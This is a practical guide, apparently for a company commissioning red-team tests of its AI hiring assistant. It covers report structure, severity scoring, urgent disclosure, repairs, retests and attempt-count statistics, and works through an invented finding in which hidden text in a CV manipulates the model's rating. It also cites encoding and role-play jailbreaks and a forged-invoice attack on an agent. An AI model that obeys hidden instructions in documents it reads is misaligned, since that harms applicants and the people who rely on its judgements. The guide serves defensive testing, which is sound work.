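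The outside tester and the engineer who reads the logs need the same protection. Whoever can stop the test should also be able to do so for a tester's sake, even when the test has stayed within every technical limit.

Keeping or sending sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, and a tester's good intentions may not be a defence. If the test might produce such images, the company needs legal advice before testing starts. If one appears unexpectedly, the tester should stop, make no copy or screenshot, and call the company's lawyer, who can advise on how to report it and what to do with the logs.

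## The written report and the plan for repairs

When testing ends, the haulage company's tester will have logs, screenshots and notes that mean little to anyone else. The company then has to work out how serious the failures are, decide what to repair and check that the repairs work.

### Why the Japanese guide has two reports

The last five of the fifteen steps in the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide cover this work.

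| Step | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Analysis | Examine the results and confirm the preconditions of each weakness with the departments concerned | Attack planner |
| 12. Testers' report | Set out what happened, with evidence, and ask the owner to check it for factual errors | Attack planner |
| 13. Final report | Judge the effect on the business and suggest repairs | System owner |
| 14. Improvement plan | Choose repairs, rank them and get management's approval | System owner, with the security, IT and risk departments |
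| 15. Follow-up | Review progress at management meetings and check the repairs | System owner |

In the first report, the testers list the dates, preconditions, routes into the system and scenarios. For each successful attack, they give their goal, their input, the system's response, their reason for counting the result as a success and the risk it creates for the system. They also suggest repairs and record whether the operators noticed the attack.

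The owner then considers how likely a real attack is, what damage it would do, whether staff could respond to it, and which repairs fit the system's schedule. In its explanatory annex, the Japan AI Safety Institute says the first report is meant to verify facts and the second to analyse business impact.

The division makes sense because the two writers know different things. The tester can show that hidden text in a CV raises the candidate's rating, but may not know how many vacancies depend on the assistant or how carefully recruiters read the original CVs. The owner knows both, but has a reason to prefer a low severity rating. If one document contains both the facts and the severity rating, an argument about severity can end with someone softening the facts.

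The institute doesn't completely separate the two. Testers discuss business impact with other departments in step 11, and senior managers may see only the report the owner wrote. The haulage company should therefore send the tester's report to the owner and the head of IT on the same day, and attach it unchanged to the final report.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) orders the work differently. The last three of its eight phases are impact assessment, reporting and remediation. A supplier that follows this order may deliver a single document that already includes its judgement of the impact. That saves time, but the supplier would be judging harm to a business it has known for only a few weeks. A buyer can ask the supplier to put that judgement in a separate chapter, so that the owner can disagree with it without changing the evidence.

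*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form on which outside researchers can report flaws to the developers of general-purpose AI systems, so that developers can reproduce the flaws and decide which to deal with first. The Japanese reports go to an owner who already knows the system, but a developer who receives a flaw report may know nothing about the sender's test, so the form has to make sense by itself. The haulage company would need something similar if its tester traced a failure to the bought model, because only the model's supplier could repair it.

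### What the sample final report leaves undone

The Japan AI Safety Institute's sample final report for the office chatbot opens with a one-page summary that lists three weaknesses and five possible repairs. It groups the seven successful or possibly successful procedures under those weaknesses. This grouping is helpful because blocking only the seven particular inputs would leave the weaknesses in place.

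A high rating means that the company must repair the current system. A medium rating lets it either repair the current system or wait until it next replaces the system, and a low rating requires no change to the current system. The sample rates prompt injection and the poor filtering of confidential documents as medium and the possible leak of hidden instructions as low, and concludes that nothing requires emergency action.

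A first-time buyer should not copy this part. Under the medium rating, the company could leave its chatbot disclosing misfiled documents until the next replacement, which could be years away. The low rating conflicts with the institute's own main guide, which says it is essential to correct even weaknesses that do no direct harm, because attackers can use them to carry out further attacks. The sample also gives a risk with medium impact (2) and low feasibility (1) a total of 4 instead of 3. Both totals count as medium, so the decision here is unaffected, but the same mistake could change the decision in another case.

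The plan for repairs is thin too. The institute tells owners to consider changes to working practices as well as to software, yet the sample's row for such changes is empty for two of the three weaknesses. For the misfiled document, the row contains only a mechanism for checking users' access rights. It omits the simplest measure, which is to have a second person check each document before an administrator uploads it. The sample also names nobody to carry out the repairs and sets no deadlines. Those details belong in the improvement plan, but the institute's published examples don't include one.

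One strength of the sample is its explanation that the low estimate of the danger from harmful text holds only while employees review the answers and no other program acts on the output. The institute warns that later changes to the system could make the risk real. The haulage company should write such conditions beside each rating, so that an engineer who later connects the assistant to another program knows which ratings to reconsider.

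### The parts of a useful report

The company can combine both Japanese reports in one file, provided that each part has a clear author.

| Part | Contents | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for decision-makers | One page with the worst findings in ordinary words, the decisions needed and their deadlines | Owner, checked by the tester |
| System version and settings | Versions of the assistant and model, instructions to the model, filters, and differences between the copy and the live system | Engineer and tester |
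| Scope | Permitted targets, testing days, days lost and changes to the limits | Tester |
| Instructions | The brief and every later change to it, since its wording can affect the success rate | Tester |
| Methods | Hands-on and automated work, graders and human checks, planted files and help from the engineer | Tester |
| Findings | One completed form for each weakness | Tester, with business harm added by the owner |
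| What the team did not test | Scenarios that the team dropped or left unfinished, with the reasons | Tester |
| Repairs and retest results | Measures, responsible people and deadlines, then the results of the retest | Owner, then the tester |

Managers will probably read only the summary, so it should state the specific decisions they need to make. A finance director can make a decision based on "Applicants can get into the top ten with hidden text, and fixing this will take the engineer eight days", but not on "The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection".

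The part on untested scenarios needs the same prominence as the findings, or managers may assume that the assistant passed tests nobody ran.

### One finding in full

The example below is invented. The exact attack text would be in a restricted annex, and a manager can understand the finding without it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | F-02: Hidden text in a CV gives an unqualified applicant the top rating |
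| System | Test copy of the CV-screening assistant, version 3.2, with the same model, instructions and ranking rule as the live version |
| Risk scenario | An applicant manipulates the rating, and the recruiter overlooks a better-qualified person |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection through the CV upload, using text that a person can't see on the page |
| Preconditions | The applicant can edit and upload a document. The tester had read the assistant's instructions, but the hidden text doesn't depend on them. The engineer gave no help |
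| Evidence | Recruiters invented four applicants for a driving job, none with a lorry licence. The tester submitted each CV ten times with the hidden text and ten times without it |
| Successes | With hidden text, the assistant gave the top rating in 23 of 40 attempts (9, 7, 5 and 2 out of 10 for the four CVs). Without it, 0 of 40 |
| Confirmation | A recruiter confirmed that none of the four met the requirements. The engineer repeated the attack on the first CV from the tester's notes and succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts |
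| Detection | The upload filter accepted every file, and no alarm went off. The tester did not check whether recruiters would notice |
| Limits | One kind of job, and CVs in English only |
| Harm | The recruiter opens only the ten top-ranked applications, so each manipulated CV can cost a qualified applicant the chance of a job |
| Severity | High: impact 3, feasibility 3, total 6 |
| Repair | Within two days, recruiters check the licence of every top-ranked driver and open the next application for each one they reject. Within two weeks, the document reader discards hidden text. Within two months, separate software checks required licences before the model rates anyone |
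| Owner | The head of recruitment is responsible for the repair, and the engineer carries it out |
| Retest | Within two weeks of the last repair, by the same tester |

The tester writes the entries from "Title" to "Limits" and can suggest technical repairs. The owner completes the rest. The head of IT settles any dispute over severity, and the form records both opinions.

The 40 attempts without hidden text matter as much as the 40 with it, because if the assistant had given the same CVs the top rating without hidden text, the company would have a different fault to repair. The 23 successes show that the attack works often enough for an applicant to bother with it. They don't show how often real applicants would succeed, because the tester chose the CVs and the wording.

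Every finding should follow the same form. *Reporting and Communication*, an online guide for testers, demonstrates a program that fills in a standard form from the test records and calculates the success rate, so nobody can leave it out. If there are only a few findings, the company can do this by hand in a blank document.

### Why software severity scores fit badly

Security firms usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access the attacker needs, and how much an attack affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services.

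Under version 3.1, which remains in wide use, finding F-02 would probably score 5.3, or medium. An outsider can easily carry out the attack over the internet, and it has a limited effect on the integrity of the ratings. A scorer could also defend 7.5 by considering that effect high, or 3.7 by treating the attack as complex because it sometimes fails for reasons outside the attacker's control.

None of these scores reflects the harm to an applicant who loses the chance of a job, because the basic score has no field for it. It also has no field for an attack's success rate. The choice between low and high complexity is a crude substitute, since it can't distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that works once in a hundred attempts.

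Failures without an attacker fit even worse. Suppose the assistant gives lower ratings to applicants with Polish names. Asking what access an attacker needs makes little sense here, but the bias could affect every vacancy and amount to illegal discrimination.

The categories for software flaws cause similar trouble. HackerOne's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* gives the example of a prompt injection that passes through several connected tools. Filing it under an older web software category loses the explanation of how the system failed. HackerOne has an interest in saying this because it sells a service with newer categories, but an engineer does need to know which tool passed on the instruction.

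Newer scores fill some of the gaps. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which is designed for agents, adjusts a CVSS score for properties such as how independently the agent acts, which tools it can use and how unpredictable it is. This would be useful for the company's invoice agent but would add little to F-02, where most of the harm comes from recruiters opening only ten applications. A reporting form published on a personal website, *findings report template*, more simply requires testers to assess harm to people separately from technical severity.

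The Japanese scale also needs adapting, because its highest impact score is for a system that stops or leaks confidential information. For F-02, the company can keep the Japanese feasibility score but take the impact score from the scale it used to choose the system, where losing the chance of a job counts as 3. It should report the success rate beside the total, not as part of it. If the IT department ranks all its software faults by CVSS, the company can record that score too, but its lower value shouldn't delay the repair.

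### Reporting urgent findings before the end

The institute tells testers to share a serious and urgent weakness immediately, before the report, and to agree beforehand on whom they will tell. Testers of European banks have four weeks for their report, which would be far too long to wait if applicants could use the weakness today.

The company has to define "urgent" before testing starts, because a tester may hesitate to alarm a client and an owner may prefer to wait. A workable rule is that a finding is urgent if the live system probably has the same weakness, someone could exploit it now, and the harm would be serious or hard to reverse. F-02 qualifies because any applicant could exploit it, and a person rejected this week may have taken another job before the final report arrives.

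The tester should telephone the owner and the head of IT about an urgent finding on the same day, then send a short note through an agreed secure channel. The note needs only the weakness, the number of successes so far, what the tester hasn't yet confirmed, and a way to limit the harm. For F-02, the recruiters could start checking licences the next morning while the tester was still running the remaining attempts. The final report should also include the finding, the time of the call and the action taken, so that the record is complete.

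### Who may read the report

The details an engineer needs to repeat an attack would also help an attacker who obtained the report. The institute asks for strict security measures to prevent leaks, but its sample final report, which is meant for managers as well as technical staff, includes the text of all seven attacks.

The haulage company should put the exact inputs, full outputs, logs and screenshots in a restricted annex. The engineer, the tester and whoever carries out the retest need it. Senior managers, the recruiters and the model supplier can usually work from the main report, though the supplier may need the evidence for a fault in its own model. The company should name everyone with access, encrypt the file and set a date for reviewing or deleting it. That date must fall after the retest, because the tester will need the original inputs.

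The main report should still list every finding, its success rate and its severity, so that limits on access to the annex are not used to hide bad results.

Some organisations hope to keep the whole report confidential through legal privilege, which protects certain communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure to an opponent or authority. The rules differ between countries. Copying a lawyer into an email rarely makes it privileged, and privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. If applicants sued, the company couldn't deny that hidden text raised ratings just because a lawyer had received the report.

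Relying on privilege is risky. In 2020, after a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to give customers who were suing it an outside security firm's report on the breach. The bank's lawyers had helped commission the report, but the court found that the bank would have obtained much the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. A red-team report that exists mainly to guide repairs could easily face the same argument.

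The company should ask its lawyer about privilege before it signs the tester's contract. If it needs advice on liability, the lawyer can write that separately and send it to very few people. The tester's report has to reach the people who make the repairs, so its writers should assume an applicant's lawyer may one day read it. They should describe what happened without guessing whether it was illegal. The company also shouldn't ask the tester to leave out serious findings, since omitting a finding would look worse in court than recording it and fixing the problem promptly.

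### From findings to repairs

The institute suggests emergency measures first, then provisional ones, then a fundamental repair. It also wants owners to combine measures that prevent, detect and respond to attacks. For F-02, discarding hidden text prevents the attack. An alarm that compares the visible page with the text the model receives would detect new attempts. The response should include a search of past applications for hidden text, because real applicants may already have used the trick. If the search finds any, recruiters can reconsider the people who missed the top ten.

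Input and output filters can catch some variations of an attack, but the institute warns that they can't guarantee protection. It recommends several layers of defence and continued adjustment. This is why the last repair for F-02 moves the licence check out of the model. An applicant may still persuade the model to give a high rating, but can no longer use that rating to get past the check.

The owner will sometimes decide against a repair, perhaps because it costs more than the harm it would prevent. The plan should then record who accepted the risk, why, and until when. If the severity is high, someone senior to the owner should sign the decision.

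In the Japanese process, the red team disbands once management has approved the improvement plan. The repairs come later, so nobody will be available to test them unless the company has already booked a retest. The institute treats another round of red teaming as optional and also allows owners to check settings or review documents. Those checks would be enough for an expired test account but not for F-02, because a filter can be switched on and still miss the hidden text.

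### Retests that can fail

A retest needs enough attempts to show whether the repair worked, and it needs more of them if the attack succeeded less often in the first test. The attack on the fourth CV succeeded in only two of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 20% and the repair has no effect, there is about an 11% chance that ten new attempts will all fail, which the tester could mistake for a successful repair. Fourteen attempts would reduce that chance to about 4%.

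Even if the saved attack fails 40 times in a row across all four CVs after the repair, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. That figure covers only the saved attack, so the tester should also try new wording, because the engineer may have blocked the original text without removing the weakness. The tester should hide some of these variations from the engineer until the repair is ready.

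The retest should include ordinary CVs as well. A document reader that discards hidden text might also remove small print, text boxes or white lettering on a coloured background, all of which honest applicants use. If the repair lowers those applicants' ratings, it introduces a new unfairness. The report should give both results, for example 0 successful attacks in 80 attempts and 2 damaged CVs out of 60.

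After the retest, the engineer can turn each finding into a permanent test. For F-02, the test would contain the four CVs with and without hidden text, the required settings, the number of attempts and a rule for passing. The rule should require a low rating, but also that the hidden text never reaches the model and that the software marks the missing licence, because the model could give the right rating by chance. A program can check the last two conditions without a language-model grader.

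The engineer should run these tests after every change to the assistant or its model. They show only whether old weaknesses have returned, so they can't replace a later engagement, but they let the next tester spend the first morning looking for new weaknesses.

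## The cases compared, and a worked scope for one system

The haulage company now has to use other organisations' experience to write a plan with dates and names. The table compares the main cases. The last row is a legal minimum, included because a supplier may quote it.

| Case | Target | Length | Testers | By hand or automated | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Office chatbot that searches internal documents | Four months in all; testing days not published | Red team of eight, including five attack planners | About 10,000 automated inputs to the model, then 100 procedures by hand on the whole system | Sample reports with three weaknesses |
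| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Over 100 Microsoft products | Not published | Microsoft's red team, with specialists | Both; shares not published | Eight lessons and five case studies; full reports not published |
| Chang and colleagues | Four versions of ChatGPT | Not published | 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals | By hand | 1,504 rated responses |
| Balazadeh and colleagues | Four general-purpose models | About two hours | 46 people in 12 groups | By hand | 32 prompts that exposed failures |
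| Dheekonda and colleagues | Llama Scout, with no application around it | About three hours | The agent's own developers | Automated, with goals in ordinary words | 573 findings drafted by software |
| Advai | CheckMate's message checker | 137 hours of work | Outside firm | 1,216 prompts, 386 of them written by people; 115 hours of human evaluation | Account of the method; full results not published |
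| PRISM Eval | Changi Airport's chatbot | About 50 hours of work | Outside firm | About 27,000 automated prompts | Account of the method; full results not published |
| Asenion | impress.ai's hiring assistant | Four months; about 120 hours of work | Outside firm | Both; shares not published | Account of the method; full results not published |
| European Commission's rules for banks | Live systems behind critical functions | At least 12 weeks of attacks | A manager and at least two testers | Not laid down | Testers' report, summary and repair plan |

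### What the cases share and where they conflict

None of these sources reports what testers found each day, so a buyer can't use them to judge whether a thirteenth day would be worth paying for. Any length for a first engagement is partly a guess. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about how to do red teaming and "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well it works.

The cases agree more about who has to take part. Testers of working applications relied on people who knew the system or its field, and none of the cases recommends letting a system's owner plan the attacks on it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the summary of Singapore's pilot, reports overwhelming support for using human experts at every stage. It adds that the testers rarely used ready-made benchmark questions, except to check for harmful content in applications open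 to the public. A supplier who plans to test the CV-screening assistant mainly with a standard set of questions would go against that experience.

The sources conflict on how useful a first round of ready-made prompts is. The Japanese team used it to guide its later manual attacks, whereas Advai learned little from it about CheckMate. The results probably differ because the teams had different purposes, since the Japanese team was testing only the model at that stage.

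The cases also differ on who should judge the results. The AI Verify Foundation concludes that human review alone will not scale and that testers need language models as graders, with people checking them. That is true for a test with 27,000 prompts, but a small engagement can rely mostly on scripted checks, which need no grader.

The overall verdicts can't be compared. The Japan AI Safety Institute's sample report calls the chatbot generally robust, although seven of 100 procedures succeeded or may have succeeded. That verdict depends on employees checking the chatbot's answers. Dreadnode's platform rated Llama Scout a "critical" risk as a model that nobody had yet built into a product.

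Two of the Singapore cases involve hiring tools like the haulage company's. Asenion tested one, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes the other, a candidate-screening tool made by the Taiwanese company Mind Interview. The testing firm Fairly AI checked it for bias using invented candidates who differed in sex, race or both. Varying both at once matters because a tool could treat women and Black applicants fairly on average and still mark down Black women. The haulage company can copy this method, but it also needs to know whether applicants can cheat.

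### Six weeks and 40 person-days

The scope below is a judgement based on these cases, and another buyer could reasonably choose different numbers. The target is the CV-screening assistant, which ranked first when the company scored its five systems.

| Time | Work | Ready at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | The owner writes the brief with the recruiters and a discrimination lawyer, and gives the model supplier and host the dates | Five ranked risk scenarios, with a definition of failure for each |
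| Week 2 | The engineer finishes the test copy; the testers write attack scenarios and check the limits with the engineer | Working accounts, invented CVs and a rehearsed emergency stop |
| Weeks 3 and 4, and two days of week 5 | The testers attack the copy for 12 working days | Findings on standard forms |
| Rest of week 5 | The lead tester completes the first report | Testers' report |
| Week 6 | The owner checks the facts, assesses the harm and proposes repairs | Final report and a repair plan for management |
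| After the repairs | The same testers carry out the retest | Retest results |

The six weeks start only when both sides have signed the contract and the model supplier has given permission.

The European Commission says the length of a bank test should depend on its scope, the number of parties, the firm's resources and the supporting information it supplies. By those criteria, the company's test should be short, because it covers one application, involves few parties and gives the testers the assistant's instructions on the first morning.

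| Person | Preparation | Testing | Report | Total person-days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two testers | – | 24 | – | **24** |
| Engineer | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | **5** |
| Recruiters | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | **4** |
| Discrimination lawyer | 1 | – | 1 | **2** |
| System owner | 2 | 1 | 2 | **5** |
| **Total** | **6.5** | **29.5** | **4** | **40** |

The testers' 24 days cover only the attacks. The lead tester will also need about two days to plan and two to write the report, and the retest may take three more. A quotation should therefore show about 31 tester-days, including the retest, which should be priced separately.

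One skilled tester could do much of the work alone, but a second is worth paying for because nobody at the company can check a specialist's work. One tester can follow up an odd rating by hand while the other writes scripts, and each can try to reproduce the other's findings. Both should come from outside the company, since no employee has attacked an AI system before.

Two recruiters share the four days. Each spends the 13 hours estimated earlier on planning, sessions and judging outputs, which leaves them a combined six hours for confirming findings and reading the report.

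Recruiters can recognise an unfair rating but may not know when it is illegal. Under EU law, a rule that looks neutral can be discriminatory if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Suppose the assistant marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. This could affect more women than men, because more women take time out to care for children, and a test that changed only the applicants' names would miss it. The lawyer spends the first day suggesting comparisons that could reveal this kind of discrimination. On the second day, the lawyer reads the findings and writes separate legal advice, but does not edit the testers' report.

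We allow two and a half days for the engineer's preparation, assuming that the company already has a spare environment. If it doesn't, preparation could easily take a week, as it did for the airport's developer, and testing should start later. The engineer is also available to the testers for two days in total, spread over the testing period, or about 80 minutes a day.

As a rough check, the owner, engineer and recruiters together spend 14 days, or 112 hours, which is close to the about 100 hours that the bank and impress.ai each spent on their tests. The total of 40 person-days is well above the 6 to 13 of many Singapore pairings, but about half the 78 that Standard Chartered and PwC expected to spend on a quality check of the bank's email tool.

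### How the testers spend their 12 days

The testers explore by hand for the first four days, run automated tests for the next three and follow up by hand for the last five, so they spend three-quarters of their time on manual work. The table shows how the first two stages cover the five risk scenarios.

| Risk scenario | First exploration | Automated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a CV raises its rating | Try several classes of technique through the application form | Repeat the five most promising techniques 60 times each |
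| One applicant's details appear in another's summary | Find out where the system keeps files together | Submit 300 applications and search for planted phrases |
| The assistant rates a group unfairly | Try the lawyer's and recruiters' comparisons | Submit 100 pairs three times, with 100 identical pairs as a check |
| The assistant rejects a qualified person by mistake | Hold two sessions with the recruiters | None, unless a pattern appears |
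| A hostile file or weak account exposes other records | Check accounts, permissions and software components | Scan the test copy for known flaws |

The identical pairs matter because a language model may rate the same CV differently when it sees it twice. If the rating changes in 8% of identical pairs, changes in eight of 100 pairs with different names are no evidence of bias. Random changes should also help and hurt each group about equally, whereas bias will mostly hurt one group. Even so, these runs can't replace a bias audit. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* lists bias audits, performance tests and risk assessments separately, and recommends repeating many such checks at different stages of buying and using a system.

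The automated runs involve about 1,800 applications. At ten seconds each, the assistant would process them in five hours. The testers need the rest of the three days to write and check scripts, correct mistakes and read the output.

Manual testing comes first because the testers don't yet know what failure looks like in this system. A script written on the first morning might count every high rating as a successful attack, although some of the invented applicants deserve one. Four days of manual exploration also show which techniques are worth repeating. But the testers may become attached to their first ideas, so they should run a limited set of known attacks on the first night, once the engineer has confirmed that the copy can't contact anyone. This takes little of their time and may show that a technique they had dismissed works.

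The automated runs come in the middle so that the testers still have time to investigate the flagged outputs. The recruiters can start judging outputs on day six, while the scripts are still running.

Manual follow-up gets the most time because the testers still have to confirm the findings, combine small weaknesses into realistic attacks, and try ideas that nobody had in week 1. Two of the five days should have no planned tasks, to leave room for the kind of improvisation the Japanese testers needed. The testers should write up each finding on the day they confirm it, and use the last afternoon to list what they would have tried with more time.

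Most scenarios should concern things that applicants could do now. The European Commission allows at most one scenario in a bank test to be based on an imagined future threat. The company could apply the same limit if a manager wanted to spend a day on a far-fetched attack.

### How many attempts are enough

The choice of 60 attempts for each technique comes from the formula applied earlier to repeated attempts. If an attack succeeds in a share p of attempts, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one success is

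$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| True success rate | 20 attempts | 59 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

To find the number of attempts needed for a chance c of seeing a success, rearrange the formula:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With c = 95% and p = 5%, this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59. Sixty is easier to remember and adds only one attempt.

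Asenion applied the same reasoning to a clean result in its stopping rule. If 300 attempts all fail, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence, called the upper 95% bound, is about 1%.

A quick estimate is three divided by the number of attempts. A bound of 1% may still be too high for a system that strangers can reach. If the true rate were 1% and 300 applicants tried the trick, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded.

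The attempts must also be independent, and repeating one CV can break that condition. If an attack works 10% of the time on half of all CVs and never on the other half, its average success rate is 5%. A tester who submits one randomly chosen CV 59 times has only about a 50% chance of seeing a success, because the attack never works on half of the CVs. Using 59 different CVs restores the 95% chance. The testers should therefore spread the 60 attempts over many invented applicants, then repeat the attack on a few of them to see how reliable it is.

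Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from each one. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports tests in which an attacking agent kept improving its method against AI agents doing customer-management work. The attacker's success rate rose from about 37% in the first round to over 85% within three rounds and almost 100% after ten. Three independent attempts would have reached 75% if every task had been equally difficult. Simply repeating an attack can therefore underestimate how often a persistent applicant would succeed, which is another reason to give follow-up more time than the scripts.

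Above all, the calculation covers only the attack the testers tried. Dheekonda and colleagues report that disguising requests by encoding them succeeded 75% of the time on Llama Scout, while wrapping them in role play succeeded every time. They count successes generously, but the difference shows how much the technique can matter. If a model had learned to refuse encoded requests, testers could fail 300 times with encoding and still not know whether role play would work.

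Results also depend on how long each attack may run. One of Dreadnode's three automated methods needed about 25 tries for each goal, while the other two needed about nine. With a limit of ten tries, the slower method would have looked much weaker than it was. The company's report should therefore give the result as "no success in 60 attempts with this technique, one submission per attempt" and leave out any overall percentage for prompt injection.

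### What to cut at half the budget

Half the money buys less than half the testing, because the test copy takes almost as long to prepare for one tester as for two. A version with 20 person-days could look like this:

| Person | Full version | Half version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Testers | 24 | 10 |
| Engineer | 5 | 4 |
| Recruiters | 4 | 2 |
| Discrimination lawyer | 2 | 1 |
| System owner | 5 | 3 |
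| **Total** | **40** | **20** |

One tester works for ten days, spending three on exploration, two on automated runs and five on follow-up. Two testers could do the same amount of work in a week, but they would have little time to think about odd results or wait for the engineer. The company saves about a week overall, because the tester finishes two days sooner and has fewer findings to write up.

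The company should cut whole scenarios before it cuts attempts. The search for hostile files and weak accounts can move to an ordinary penetration test, and the recruiters can look for mistaken rejections during normal quality checks. The tester keeps the other three scenarios. The leak test stays because a script can run it with little effort and detect a failure with certainty.

For text hidden in CVs, the tester should repeat three techniques instead of five, still 60 times each. Repeating all five 30 times each would take about as long, but the chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, if it works 5% of the time, would fall from 95% to 79%. Managers may prefer the longer list because it looks more thorough. If they choose it, the report must give the number of attempts beside each technique.

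The smaller team has other drawbacks. With only one recruiter, the company won't learn where its own experts disagree about a fair rating. The engineer will have to reproduce the findings because there is no second tester. The lawyer can advise on the comparisons but will have time to read only the most serious findings.

The network check, the emergency stop, the retest and the list of untested scenarios should stay. The list will be longer, and managers will need it if they later ask why nobody found a particular fault. If the company can't afford even 20 person-days, it should run the scripted checks itself and call them scripted checks, so that nobody mistakes them for a red-team engagement.

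### If the system were an agent or a predictive model

The company may want to test its invoice agent next, once the payment service has agreed. The total could stay at 40 person-days, and a reasonable division is 24 days for the testers, eight for the engineer, three for someone who handles invoices and five for the owner. The engineer gets the lawyer's two days and one of the recruiters' days because he or she has to build an imitation payment service and a way to reset everything between attempts. Preparation will probably take three weeks.

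Some judgements become easier, because a script can check whether the imitation service received a payment. But the testers should record every tool request as well as every payment, because an agent might refuse to pay a forged invoice after it had already replaced the real supplier's bank details with the criminal's. The payment for the next genuine invoice would then go to the criminal. The AI Verify Foundation considers it necessary to check the steps inside an application when testing agents.

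Each attempt also takes longer. If an attack and a reset take five minutes and somebody has to watch, three seven-hour days allow about 250 attempts, enough to repeat four techniques 60 times each. Those techniques should differ widely. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, no single attack strategy dominated, so using all 250 attempts on the most famous one would leave large gaps in coverage.

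A predictive model changes the plan more. If the company replaced the assistant with a model that scored applicants from the boxes they filled in on a form, the testers would normally no longer need to test for prompt injection. They would look instead for the smallest change that turns a rejection into an interview, such as claiming five years' driving experience instead of four. One of the two testers should be a data scientist, and the 12 days might be split into two of exploration, six of automated search and four of follow-up.

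Dheekonda and colleagues describe two ways to search. Testers who can see inside the model can calculate which changes to a case will affect the answer most. Others have to submit many slightly different cases and use the answers to find where the model's decision changes. Dreadnode's agent offers both methods, but the team's published trial covered only a language model, so its three hours don't indicate how long this search would take. The recruiters would still have to check whether the cases are realistic, because a program may find that a 19-year-old with 20 years' experience gets an interview, and no applicant could make that claim convincingly.

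Most predictive models give the same answer to the same input every time, so testers usually learn no more from submitting an application 60 times than from submitting it once. They should instead draw at least 59 rejected applications at random and search for a plausible change to each that would get the applicant an interview. If they find no such change for any of the 59, the 95% upper bound on the share of all rejected applications that could be turned into interviews is about 5%, for that search method and the changes they allowed.
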